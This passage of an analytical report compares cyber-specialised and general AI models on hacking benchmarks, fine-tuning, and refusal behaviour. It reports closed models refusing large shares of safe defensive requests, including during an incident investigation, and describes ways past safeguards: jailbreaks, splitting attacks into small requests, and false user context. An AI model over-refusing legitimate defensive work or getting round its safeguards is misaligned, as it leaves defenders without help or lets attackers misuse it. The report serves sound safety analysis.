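Marginal risk also depends on how many results differ between the two models, arguably more than on their totals. With the 20-to-14 split described above, Astra alone would solve 96 challenges, but a user with both models would solve 110. GPT-6 Cyber would therefore add 14 successes despite its lower score. If its 90 successes were all among Astra's 96, it would add none.

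The ExploitGym gap needs a similar check. By the rough method, the specialised model's lead of 48.5% to 42.4% would be distinguishable from chance only on a test of about 500 tasks or more, although a task-by-task comparison could need fewer. The specialised model also scored higher on ExploitGym in June and August, which makes the lead more believable, though all three results may share a bias, such as fewer refusals.

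### The Linux and Firefox campaigns

The largest numbers in favour of GPT-6 Cyber come from searches of real software. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated pipeline that looks for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, then checks them, works out whether an attacker could exploit them, and drafts patches. In one run with OpenAI's cyber model, the pipeline confirmed and generated patches for 948 local privilege-escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it.

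The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or roughly $1,280 per flaw (Kovacs, 2026, *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*). Shao reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown.

Bot Mutiny compares GPT-6 Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol on Linux vulnerabilities, using the same research harness (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work) for both. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, 5.7 times as many as the 166 that GPT-5.6 Sol had built.

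The shared harness rules out one possible cause of the difference, but at least two remain, because GPT-6 Cyber is from a newer generation than Sol and has also had security training. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to run Sol, GPT-5.6-Cyber, Astra and GPT-6 Cyber on the same version of the kernel with the same budget. Comparing Sol with Astra would measure the effect of the new generation, and comparing Astra with GPT-6 Cyber would measure the effect of the security training. The published comparison includes only Sol and GPT-6 Cyber, and their runs took place months apart, while maintainers were still patching the kernel.

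In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws in "a popular operating system kernel" that could lead to privilege escalation. If that kernel was Linux, the result is weak evidence of how much specialisation adds within a single generation. The 400 flaws are about 2.4 times Sol's 166, but Sol's figure counts working exploits. If 55% of the flaws led to exploits, the rate GPT-6 Cyber later achieved, there would be about 220 exploits, only a third more than Sol's total. Both ratios are uncertain because the identity of the kernel is a guess and the amount of searching may have differed.

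A model's hacking success can increase by a large multiple without specialised training. Anthropic had its general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's engine for web-page code, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, also a general-purpose model, the new model succeeded 181 times, a ninety-fold increase. The ratio looks extreme because it starts from only two successes, but going from almost never succeeding to routinely succeeding is a bigger change than the one OpenAI saw on Linux.

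By November, Sol was also an outdated baseline for finding kernel flaws in bulk. TechSpot (2026) reported in September that GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities across major open-source projects, including Linux. The number of catalogued flaws fixed in each kernel release had risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. Several AI systems contributed to that rise, so comparing GPT-6 Cyber's count only with that of Sol, a model from July, overstates what GPT-6 Cyber added to the tools available in November.

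In the Firefox campaign, OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. Bot Mutiny reports that the model also showed 30 known issues to be more serious than people had thought. This fits OpenAI's aim, already stated for GPT-5.6-Cyber, of training models to judge severity accurately. Mozilla's classification makes the campaign a better test of real value than a benchmark score, and Mozilla has since released fixes for many of the flaws. However, the campaign doesn't show how much skill specialisation added, because there is no count for Astra searching the same code. Specialisation added very little if Astra would have found 75 of the 81, but a great deal if it would have found only 20.

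### Specialisation compared with a new generation

The table shows the numerical results both as a change in percentage points and as the share of the weaker model's failures that disappeared. The first five rows compare a specialised model with its own base model, and the last three compare one model generation with the next.

| Change | Test | Scores | Points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
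| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber | CyberGym | 81.8% to 85.6% | +3.8 | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber | SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% to 69.8% | +6.7 | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber | ExploitGym, June | 25.95% to 39.5% | +13.55 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6 Cyber | ExploitGym | 42.4% to 48.5% | +6.1 | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6 Cyber | FrontierCyber, 288 challenges | 33.3% to 31.3% | −2.1 | none |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber | ExploitGym | 32.1% to 48.5% | +16.4 | 24% |
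| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCyber, 226 challenges | 15% to 38% | +23 | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | CyScenarioBench | 27% to 59% | +32 | 44% |

On both scales, the new generation added more skill than specialisation did in November. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 16.4 points higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is 2.7 times its 6.1-point gain over Astra. Astra, a general-purpose model with no specialised round of training, therefore scored 10.3 points higher than the previous generation's specialised model.

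That distance also allows a comparison for August. Whatever Sol scored, the new generation added 10.3 points more than specialisation did, provided that OpenAI ran all these tests in the same way. If Sol got 25%, for example, specialisation added 7.1 points and the new generation added 17.4. If Sol got 30%, they added 2.1 and 12.4.

OpenAI changed its ExploitGym set-up over the summer. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had beaten it on a new, more secure implementation of the test, yet the later figure for GPT-5.6-Cyber is only 32.1%. If that figure comes from the new implementation, the change in set-up lowered GPT-5.5-Cyber's score by more than 7 points, which would exceed the 6.1-point gain from specialisation in November. The June row of the table is therefore not directly comparable with the others.

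Irregular also found that successful FrontierCyber runs by Astra, the new-generation model, would cost substantially less than Sol's at the same price per token. GPT-5.6-Cyber, however, used more tokens than Sol.

GPT-5.6-Cyber led OpenAI's best public general-purpose model on ExploitGym for only 24 days, from its announcement on 10 August to the release of Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's vetting kept most people from using GPT-5.6-Cyber during that time. People refused access in August could then use Astra, a more skilled model, although its public version had its own refusals and filters.

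### Gaps in the evidence

All three pairs come from OpenAI. Google and Anthropic have mostly offered vetted defenders strong general-purpose models with fewer restrictions, which leaves no specialised model to compare. The results therefore measure what one developer's training did to models that were already among the best in the world. The same training might add more skill to a weaker model with more left to learn, and another company's methods might work better or worse.

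OpenAI also chose most of the tests. A company naturally tests the skills it set out to improve, which tends to make specialisation look broader than it is. The least favourable result for GPT-6 Cyber came from FrontierCyber, an outside company's test with no expected route to a solution, and this is probably not a coincidence. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing two August results in which its new product lost.

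Differences in skill are hardest to separate from differences in willingness. In the August tests, Sol ran with its filters off but could still refuse requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber had been trained to refuse less. Sol's win on ExploitBench suggests that refusals didn't greatly lower its scores there, but they may have lowered its score on the zero-day test, where the request for the greatest possible impact looks more like an attack.

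A better control would be a version of the general-purpose model trained only to refuse less. OpenAI's May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was close to this. Comparing the preview with the more capable June version, at equal token budgets, would come closer to isolating the skill added by training for hacking than any of the three published pairs.

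## Training data and later fine-tuning

OpenAI can decide who uses its specialised models, but it can't stop other people from making their own. They would need a capable open-weight model, some skill in training models, computing power, and training data. If the useful data is public, restricting a specialised model delays misuse only until someone repeats the work. Few people can repeat it if the data is private.

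### Public records, private records and practice

Most records of known software flaws are public. When maintainers of open-source software fix a flaw, they publish the corrected code and often describe the flaw. Entrants in hacking competitions also publish accounts of how they solved the challenges. The training data of general-purpose models probably already includes much of this material, so fine-tuning them on it may add little.

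Private records come from work that clients pay for and rarely publish, such as authorised attacks on their own systems, investigations of break-ins, and reports of unfixed flaws. Security firms, large software companies and governments hold most of these records, often under a duty of confidentiality. The records probably contain much that public accounts leave out. For example, a competition write-up explains the route that worked on a puzzle designed to be solvable, while a professional tester's notes may also cover the routes that failed on a real system.

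In a practice environment, the model produces its own training material by attempting tasks on an isolated copy of some software, and a program checks whether each attempt worked. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) explains that security suits this approach because a successful attack usually leaves clear evidence, such as access the attacker shouldn't have, so no expert has to grade each attempt. Public records can supply the tasks. ExploitGym contains 869 tasks, all built on real vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. ExploitGym is a test, but an environment that can score a model can generally help train one too.

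A program can easily confirm that an exploit ran, but it is much harder to check automatically whether a real security team would have missed the intrusion. Irregular's CyScenarioBench comes closer to testing this, with simulated employees and monitoring that responds to the attacker, but Irregular keeps the tasks private. Realistic networks are also slow to build; AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. An outsider could therefore practise exploiting known flaws fairly easily, but staying hidden would be much harder to practise.

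Strong models add to the available material. Anthropic built one of its exploit-writing tests from crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. A developer with a strong model and plenty of computing power can build a similar private collection without buying records from others, which favours companies that are already ahead.

### What developers disclose

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber, it named the skills that the specialised training was meant to improve but did not describe the training data. It left further evaluations for a later system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks).

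Anthropic describes Opus 5's training data just as generally, listing public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It says that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill the model has in this area "likely" comes from general improvement. The hedge is reasonable because a developer knows which tasks it set but can't easily trace a skill to particular documents in an enormous dataset.

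Neither account covers how much material came from private security work or how closely the training tasks resembled the published tests. Training on tasks much like those in ExploitGym could explain why GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol there but lower on ExploitBench. The missing information about sources also makes it hard to estimate how long a competitor or a criminal group would need to produce something similar.

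### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of training a model for hacking. To find out what an attacker could do with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing the model in August 2025. The paper assumes an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

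For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 competition challenges, then tested it on held-out professional-level challenges and five simulated networks. Its score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. On the simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The team tried several other ways to improve the results, but none added more than four percentage points.

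According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

The same effort improved the biology results much more. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to removing refusals and teaching the model to search the web better. Neither helped with hacking, because the original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber test tasks and web searches turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, problems that have little to do with security.

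OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result because it wanted to release the model, but it was also better placed than almost any attacker to get the most out of the training. The data was the weaker part of the study. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their collection was fairly small and contained no real zero-days. The study therefore doesn't show whether the gain was small because competition challenges are poor training material or because gpt-oss was too weak in general to benefit from better material.

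Results from OpenAI's later models support the second explanation but don't prove it. In June 2026, further training removed about a fifth of GPT-5.5's failures on three security tests. Before that training, GPT-5.5 was already far stronger than gpt-oss and much less prone to the basic mistakes that held gpt-oss back. But OpenAI may have used much better data for GPT-5.5, and some of the gain may have come from fewer refusals.

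Outsiders can now also start from stronger models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked fourth on a general index of model ability in July 2026. The small gain from fine-tuning gpt-oss is therefore a poor guide to what the same effort would achieve today.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, which means training on the answers of a stronger model. The timing makes this accusation doubtful. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, pointed out that Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, too short a time to collect the answers, train a model and release it. If distillation does transfer security skill, though, an outsider could copy some of a specialised model's ability without seeing its training data.

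### What $36 bought in 2025

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, studied an attacker with far less money. They limited themselves to eight hours of computing on one high-end processor, at a total cost of less than $36, to improve an open-weight coding model. The model received no outside knowledge and no help from a stronger model. Its success rate on 36 tasks from a competition for high-school students rose by more than 40% relative to its starting rate.

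The model started at 58%, so a 40% relative gain brings it to about 81%, or roughly eight more tasks. The starting figure counts only the first attempt at each task, while the improved figure allows repeated attempts, so some of the gain comes from retrying.

The researchers compared five ways an attacker could spend the money: letting the model make more attempts, letting each attempt run longer, having the model revise its instructions after a failure, training it on its own successes, and having it redesign how it organised its work. Revising the instructions gave the largest gain. Training on a small number of successes helped with similar tasks the model had not seen, but longer training made its attempts less varied, so it benefited less from repeated tries.

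These gains depend on whether the target changes in response to a failed attack. An attacker with a copy of a program can fail, reset the copy and start again unnoticed, whereas a live login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. Wei and colleagues found that retrying, which takes little computing power, helped most when the target could be reset, while an attacker with a single chance has to improve the model beforehand, which takes more. Their method is therefore more relevant to searching for flaws in software than to breaking into a monitored network.

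OpenAI had vastly more resources than the other team but gained almost nothing from fine-tuning. Much of the difference in results probably comes from how the studies counted success. OpenAI credited the model with a success if any of 12 attempts worked, so its scores included much of the benefit of retrying even before fine-tuning. Its professional-level challenges were also much harder than those in a high-school competition. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on OpenAI's set. They thought this might be practical for someone searching open-source code, but would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

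Wei's *The "Bubble" of Risk* extends the concern to closed models whose makers let customers fine-tune them or query them repeatedly. Small sums now buy far more than they did. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy cost about $50 with the model's safeguards off. A slightly smaller sum had bought about eight high-school tasks in the Princeton study.

### How security data weakens safety behaviour

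Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour unintentionally. In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) fine-tuned four small open-weight models on about 55,000 pairs of instructions and answers. The answers described malicious actions but contained no working harmful code.

The researchers put each model through more than 14,000 automated tests in seven categories, before and after fine-tuning. They also trained another version of each model on the same material, reworded to add warnings, legal limits and defensive context. The table shows how often the models failed tests of prompt injection, in which someone plants text to make a model ignore its instructions.

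| Model | Original | After security data | After reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.6% | 63.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8% | 71.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 9.5% | 72.0% | 4.2% |

Failure rates rose in all seven categories for all four models after fine-tuning. Misinformation had the highest rates, between 72.9% and 77.5%. It was also the only category in which every model did slightly worse after fine-tuning on the reworded data (19.0% to 22.4%) than before any fine-tuning (14.9% to 17.6%).

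Earlier research had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, so fine-tuning itself, rather than the security content, might have caused the decline. The reworded version makes that explanation less likely, because it covered the same subjects yet left the models safer than before in six of the seven categories. How the answers presented the material evidently mattered more than the subject or the fine-tuning. ElZemity and colleagues say the reworded data preserves technical usefulness, but they tested safety and running time, not security skill.

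The tests also cover much more than hacking. A model could fail by producing insults or naming software packages that don't exist, and neither would help someone break into a company. The result is most relevant to a security team that fine-tunes a small model for its own use and doesn't check what else has changed. A deliberate attacker would want to remove the refusals anyway, and Wallace and colleagues nearly eliminated them in gpt-oss while preserving its general ability.

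The training data looked malicious, so many commercial models refused to help the researchers make it safer. The researchers instead used an open-weight model, which they could run on their own machines.

### Holding cyber skill back

Developers can also try to keep a general-purpose model from becoming good at hacking. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", that is, to lower the model's cyber skills while leaving its other abilities intact.

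Opus 4.7 was about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6 but more capable overall, according to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. The Decoder reported that its score on one coding test rose from 53.4% to 64.3%. Hacking skill usually rises with coding skill, so the flat cyber result is consistent with a successful reduction in hacking skill. However, Anthropic has not published results for a version of Opus 4.7 without the reduction, which would be the proper comparison. The model also kept a good deal of hacking skill, scoring 73.1% on CyberGym against 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the blogger jcmunera.

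Anthropic described a milder measure for its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that it "intentionally avoided training" them on cyber tasks. This limited their practice at such tasks, but they may still have known about hacking. The table uses Anthropic's figures to compare the two models with Claude Mythos 5, all with their safeguards off. In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model looks for a flaw in open-source software and then tries to exploit it.

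| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147, working exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, even though its training avoided cyber tasks. On the Firefox test, its failure rate was nearly half lower, a larger proportional reduction than OpenAI's specialised training achieved on any of its published tests. On CyScenarioBench, the failure rate was only about an eighth lower. This is better evidence that hacking skill comes with general ability than Anthropic's earlier statement about Mythos Preview, because Anthropic says it deliberately left cyber tasks out of the training of two successive models.

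Anthropic describes Opus 5 as close in general intelligence to Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Opus 5 is almost equal to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. This gap would fit the idea that withholding practice at writing exploits limits a model's ability to write them. But it supports that idea only if Mythos 5 did practise on such tasks, which Anthropic's statements about Opus 5 do not confirm or rule out.

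The gap also depends on the test. AISI judged an early version of Opus 5 similar to Mythos 5 on its cyber evaluations. That version completed The Last Ones, a test set in a weakly defended network, in 8 of 10 attempts. Breaking into such a network probably requires less original exploit-writing than breaking into a modern browser, so an attacker with easier targets may gain almost as much from Opus 5 as from Mythos 5.

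Removing a subject from the training data altogether might be more effective, but evidence from biology is discouraging. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology-related material in gpt-oss's early training, yet the model still matched o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction, on biology tests. Security material would probably be harder to filter, because bug reports and patches also teach a model to write safe code.

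Lower hacking skill, unlike a filter, still protects people if an attacker bypasses the filter or steals the model. It also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need working exploits too, and exploit-writing is where Opus 5 is weakest. Anthropic can lift a block for an approved customer through its Cyber Verification Program, but doing so doesn't add skills the model never learned.

Anthropic avoids this problem with its strongest models by keeping the skill and varying the safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model in two forms, with extra safeguards in Fable that prevent certain cybersecurity and biology tasks. Approved defenders using Mythos 5.1 get the model's full ability, but so would anyone who stole it.

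## What the models refuse

OpenAI's general-purpose and specialised models differ far more in what they refuse than in skill. In an OpenAI test from August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of advanced security requests and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%. No published gap in skill between the two kinds of model is nearly that wide, so a specialised model's main advantage for a criminal may be that it refuses less. How much that would help depends on whether the criminal could have got past the general-purpose model's refusals or found another model that doesn't refuse.

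### OpenAI's August test

Either system-level safeguards or the model itself can block a request, and OpenAI's access tiers address the two separately. Daybreak Blue, the tier OpenAI recommends to most approved defenders, provides Sol without the system-level safeguards. Sol still refuses some requests, such as simulated attacks on live systems. For those, customers need Daybreak Red, which offers GPT-5.6-Cyber.

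To measure the difference, OpenAI compiled requests for advanced work, including combining flaws into a longer attack, bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges on a machine. The completion rate is the share of these requests that a model answered.

| Model and access | What OpenAI changed | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Lifted the system-level safeguards | 2.0% |
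| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Trained an earlier model to refuse less | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Trained a newer model to refuse still less | 95.0% |

Security researchers were right to complain that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing them. It refused about 43 in every 100 requests, while its successor refused 5.

The test counts answers regardless of quality, so 95.0% doesn't measure how many attacks would work. OpenAI created the test specifically to measure the reduction in refusals, and probably filled it with requests that Sol tends to decline, so a defender using Daybreak Blue to review code or analyse malware would presumably have far fewer than 98% of requests refused.

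### Which layer does the refusing

Lifting the safeguard filters raised Sol's completion rate by only half a percentage point, because Sol still declined 98% of requests without them. The filters may be able to block nearly all the same requests, so their small effect here doesn't mean they are weak. To find out, OpenAI would have to test them with a model that rarely refuses, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

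An outside test seems to contradict this result. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave 1,290 security requests to each of ten models, seven closed and three open-weight. Of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, 99.5% came from the provider's filters or an automatic switch to another model. All of Sol's refusals came from the filters.

Part of the explanation is the order in which the layers act. If a filter stops a request first, the model cannot decline it, and the block is attributed to the filter even where both would have refused. But Sol processed an average of 26,533 tokens before the filter stopped it, so in at least some cases it had already started work. The researchers had also told every model how to signal that it was declining for safety reasons, and Sol never did.

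OpenAI's skill tests support the same conclusion. Sol with its filters lifted beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, which it could not have done if it had refused 98% of that work. Sol's own refusals therefore seem strong against the requests in OpenAI's refusal test but much weaker when it works as an agent on a copy of some software in an isolated environment. The two kinds of request may deserve different treatment, because an exploit that runs only in a test environment has not yet harmed anyone.

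If this reading is right, the completion rates for writing exploits, at least, would greatly understate the effect of moving from ordinary access to Daybreak Blue (1.5% to 2.0%), because that step removes the layer that was stopping this work. They would also overstate the effect of moving from Blue to Red (2.0% to 95.0%).

The filters on newer models act sooner. GPT-6.1 Sol used an average of 262 tokens before a refusal, and 863 of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals were immediate. A late refusal may come after the model has already done the work. Saebo and colleagues found 12 requests to two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, that ended in a recorded refusal even though a working demonstration or exploit was already in the model's workspace.

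### Safe requests and risky ones

A filter that blocked everything would stop every attacker but be useless to defenders, so CyberDualEval measures whether models can distinguish safe requests from risky ones. For each of 430 pieces of software with known flaws, it makes three requests: find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write a working exploit.

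The researchers count every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. Demonstrations are harder to classify because some only crash a program, while others are nearly finished attacks. Three security experts scored each demonstration from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that would leave an attacker less work to do. The main analysis counts scores of 1 and 2 as safe, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

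To check the scores, the researchers asked two open-weight models to write exploits with and without a working demonstration to start from. The models' combined successes rose from 25 to 35 out of 48 with demonstrations scored 3, and from 36 to 52 out of 54 with demonstrations scored 4. The samples are small, and a demonstration scored 4 is practically an exploit already, but the results support setting the cutoff below 3.

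Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5. They also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The table shows how the models treated the two groups of demonstrations, and how often they succeeded at risky requests of all kinds in the part of the benchmark where the researchers could check the result.

| Models | Safe demonstrations refused | Risky demonstrations refused | Success on risky requests |
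|---|---|---|---|
| The five strictest closed models | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% | 41.4% |
| Three open-weight models | Almost none | Almost none | 59.3% to 63.6% |

None of the closed models was good at telling the safer demonstrations from the riskier ones. Opus 4.8 refused the safer ones more often. The five strictest models refused all demonstrations, including the 157 that the experts considered safe.

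For Astra, that rule explains nearly all the wrongful refusals. It declined only 5 of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw. A developer that had decided to refuse all demonstrations would consider Astra's record almost perfect, so the 28% reflects disagreement about whether demonstrations should be refused more than mistakes in classifying requests. In nearly a fifth of paired judgements, the experts themselves disagreed about whether a demonstration should be refused.

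Opus 5.5 had the highest refusal rate. It must have refused about 209 of the 430 requests for an explanation, nearly half, even though explaining flaws is ordinary defensive work. However, all but five of its refusals were automatic switches to the older Opus 5, and the researchers stopped each test when the switch happened. A real user might have got a useful answer from Opus 5.

Saebo and colleagues also added realistic background about the user to a smaller set of requests and tested five of the models on them. Three hardly changed. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but it answered only 37.0% to 50.7% of the safe ones, down from 53.4%, so honest users can get less help by explaining themselves. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate on risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%, depending on the background, so a false explanation can get a user help that the model would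 otherwise refuse.

### Judging a request by its content

Because users can lie about the purpose of a request, one proposal is to ignore the stated purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two requests that differ in their opening words but call for the same actions. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. To develop their alternative, the researchers had security experts label many requests without considering the user's stated purpose. Most of the researchers work at Irregular, the company behind FrontierCyber.

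The framework rates each request on five properties:

- **Contribution to an attack:** how much of the work of an attack the answer would do.
- **Offensive risk:** how much harm that attack could cause.
- **Technical complexity:** how much expertise the answer contains.
- **Defensive benefit:** how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- **Expected frequency:** how often legitimate users ask for such a thing.

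The danger of an answer depends on how much it raises an attacker's chance of success and how bad success would be. Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the chance rises. An answer that gives an attacker most of what they need still adds little if they could have found the same help through a web search. This is the idea of marginal risk applied to a single request. On contribution alone, checking code for flaws rates as minimal, writing exploits for those flaws as meaningful, and going on to find and attack real targets as full or nearly full.

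One answer may help with several attacks, and the framework does not specify whether to average their harm ratings or use the worst one. If an answer could support ten attacks, nine rated 1 on a five-point scale and one rated 5, the average is 1.4, which looks safe, but the worst case is 5. Many technical answers could play some small part in a disaster, so a model that strictly followed a worst-case rule would refuse a great many ordinary requests.

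Linder and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can defeat the framework by splitting an attack into small requests that each contribute little. They cite GTG-1002, an attack that Anthropic reported in 2025, as a real case. A rule applied to one request at a time can't catch this, however well the ratings are set. They conclude that a developer also needs system-level controls that assess a user's requests together. The model's refusals and the surrounding safeguards therefore serve partly different purposes, even where they overlap almost completely on single requests.

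The ratings also depend on judgement. Linder and colleagues report only minor disagreement among their experts about contribution. In CyberDualEval, which scores something very similar, pairs of experts chose the same level on a four-level scale only 52.5% of the time. Experts who helped design a scale probably agree more in their ratings than experts who are given it with instructions, and a developer training a model on thousands of ratings would have raters more like the second group.

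Ignoring the user's purpose also has a drawback, because an authorised tester and a criminal who send the same words get the same answer. The framework uses expected frequency as a partial substitute for purpose, on the reasoning that requests legitimate users rarely make are more likely to be malicious. But investigating a serious break-in is also rare, and it often involves handling the attacker's tools and commands. A low expected frequency would count against the defender when help is most valuable. Only information from outside the request, such as a verified identity, can distinguish that defender from an attacker.

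### How far refusals hold

The difference between 2.0% and 95.0% would be a difference in risk only if determined attackers could not get round the refusals and had nothing else to use. In an invented example of 100 malicious requests, Sol with its filters off would answer 2 and GPT-5.6-Cyber would answer 95, a difference of 93. If attackers could get past half of Sol's refusals, Sol would answer 51 and the difference would fall to 44. If they could get past nine in ten, it would fall to about 5.

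There is much less information on how well the refusals hold than on how often they occur. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI describes Astra as substantially more resistant than earlier models to jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. That comparison doesn't show how often a skilled attacker would succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats single prepared inputs and conversations over several turns as separate tests, which is sensible because a model may resist one kind better than the other.

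Even a precise rate would be hard to interpret. If a model resisted 99% of independent attempts to misuse it, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failures and providers may close their accounts. A rate from a broad test that mixes cyberattacks with other subjects would be even less useful, because a model may be much easier to mislead in cybersecurity, where nearly every request could have a legitimate purpose.

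Safeguards matter most for Astra, which completed none of the risky requests in CyberDualEval with its safeguards on but solved Zero Energy every time with its cyber safeguards disabled. An attacker who got past those safeguards would have little reason to want GPT-6 Cyber, which is only slightly more skilled than Astra on the tests published so far.

The other condition, that attackers have no substitute, already looks doubtful. None of the three open-weight models in CyberDualEval refused more than 10 of the 1,290 requests. Attackers willing to use one of those already have a model that rarely refuses, so GPT-5.6-Cyber would add risk only through its better answers.

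### The cost to defenders

Refusals also hinder defenders. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that they hinder defenders more than attackers. When a commercial model refuses to analyze malware or explain an exploit, a security team that relies on it loses time because an analyst has to do the work by hand. Bianco argues that attackers don't need a jailbreak, since they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates.

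Bianco's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. When the company tried to investigate with its usual commercial model, the model refused. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which delayed its response. It could switch because hosting such models is its business, and most companies lack that expertise. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback model that won't.

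CyberDualEval gives this complaint some support. With refusals counted as failures, the open-weight models succeeded at 61.9% to 68.2% of the safe requests that the researchers could check, more than any closed model. When Opus 5.5 did answer a safe request, it succeeded 78.1% of the time. All those answers were explanations, so the comparison isn't exact, but Opus 5.5, the stronger model, seems to have scored lower because of refusals rather than a lack of skill.

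Astra's filters apply to attackers as well as defenders, so the claim that attackers lose nothing goes too far. An attacker who wants to use Astra must either get around the filters or settle for another model, and one who settles loses whatever Astra would have done better. That loss shrinks as open-weight models improve, while the harm that a wrongful refusal does to a defender stays the same.

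OpenAI had conceded two weeks before Bianco wrote that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work", and it lifts them for approved users in response. Daybreak Blue covers incident response and malware analysis, the kind of work Hugging Face needed done. Axios lists Cisco itself among the companies that can build OpenAI's models into their security products.

This answer works best for organisations that apply before they need it. A company that discovers the refusals during a break-in has to seek approval while the attacker is still in its systems, or find another model, as Hugging Face did. Small firms and volunteer maintainers of open-source software are probably the least likely to have applied in advance, and the people attacking them can use the same open-weight models as other attackers.

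## Who is given access, and how use is watched

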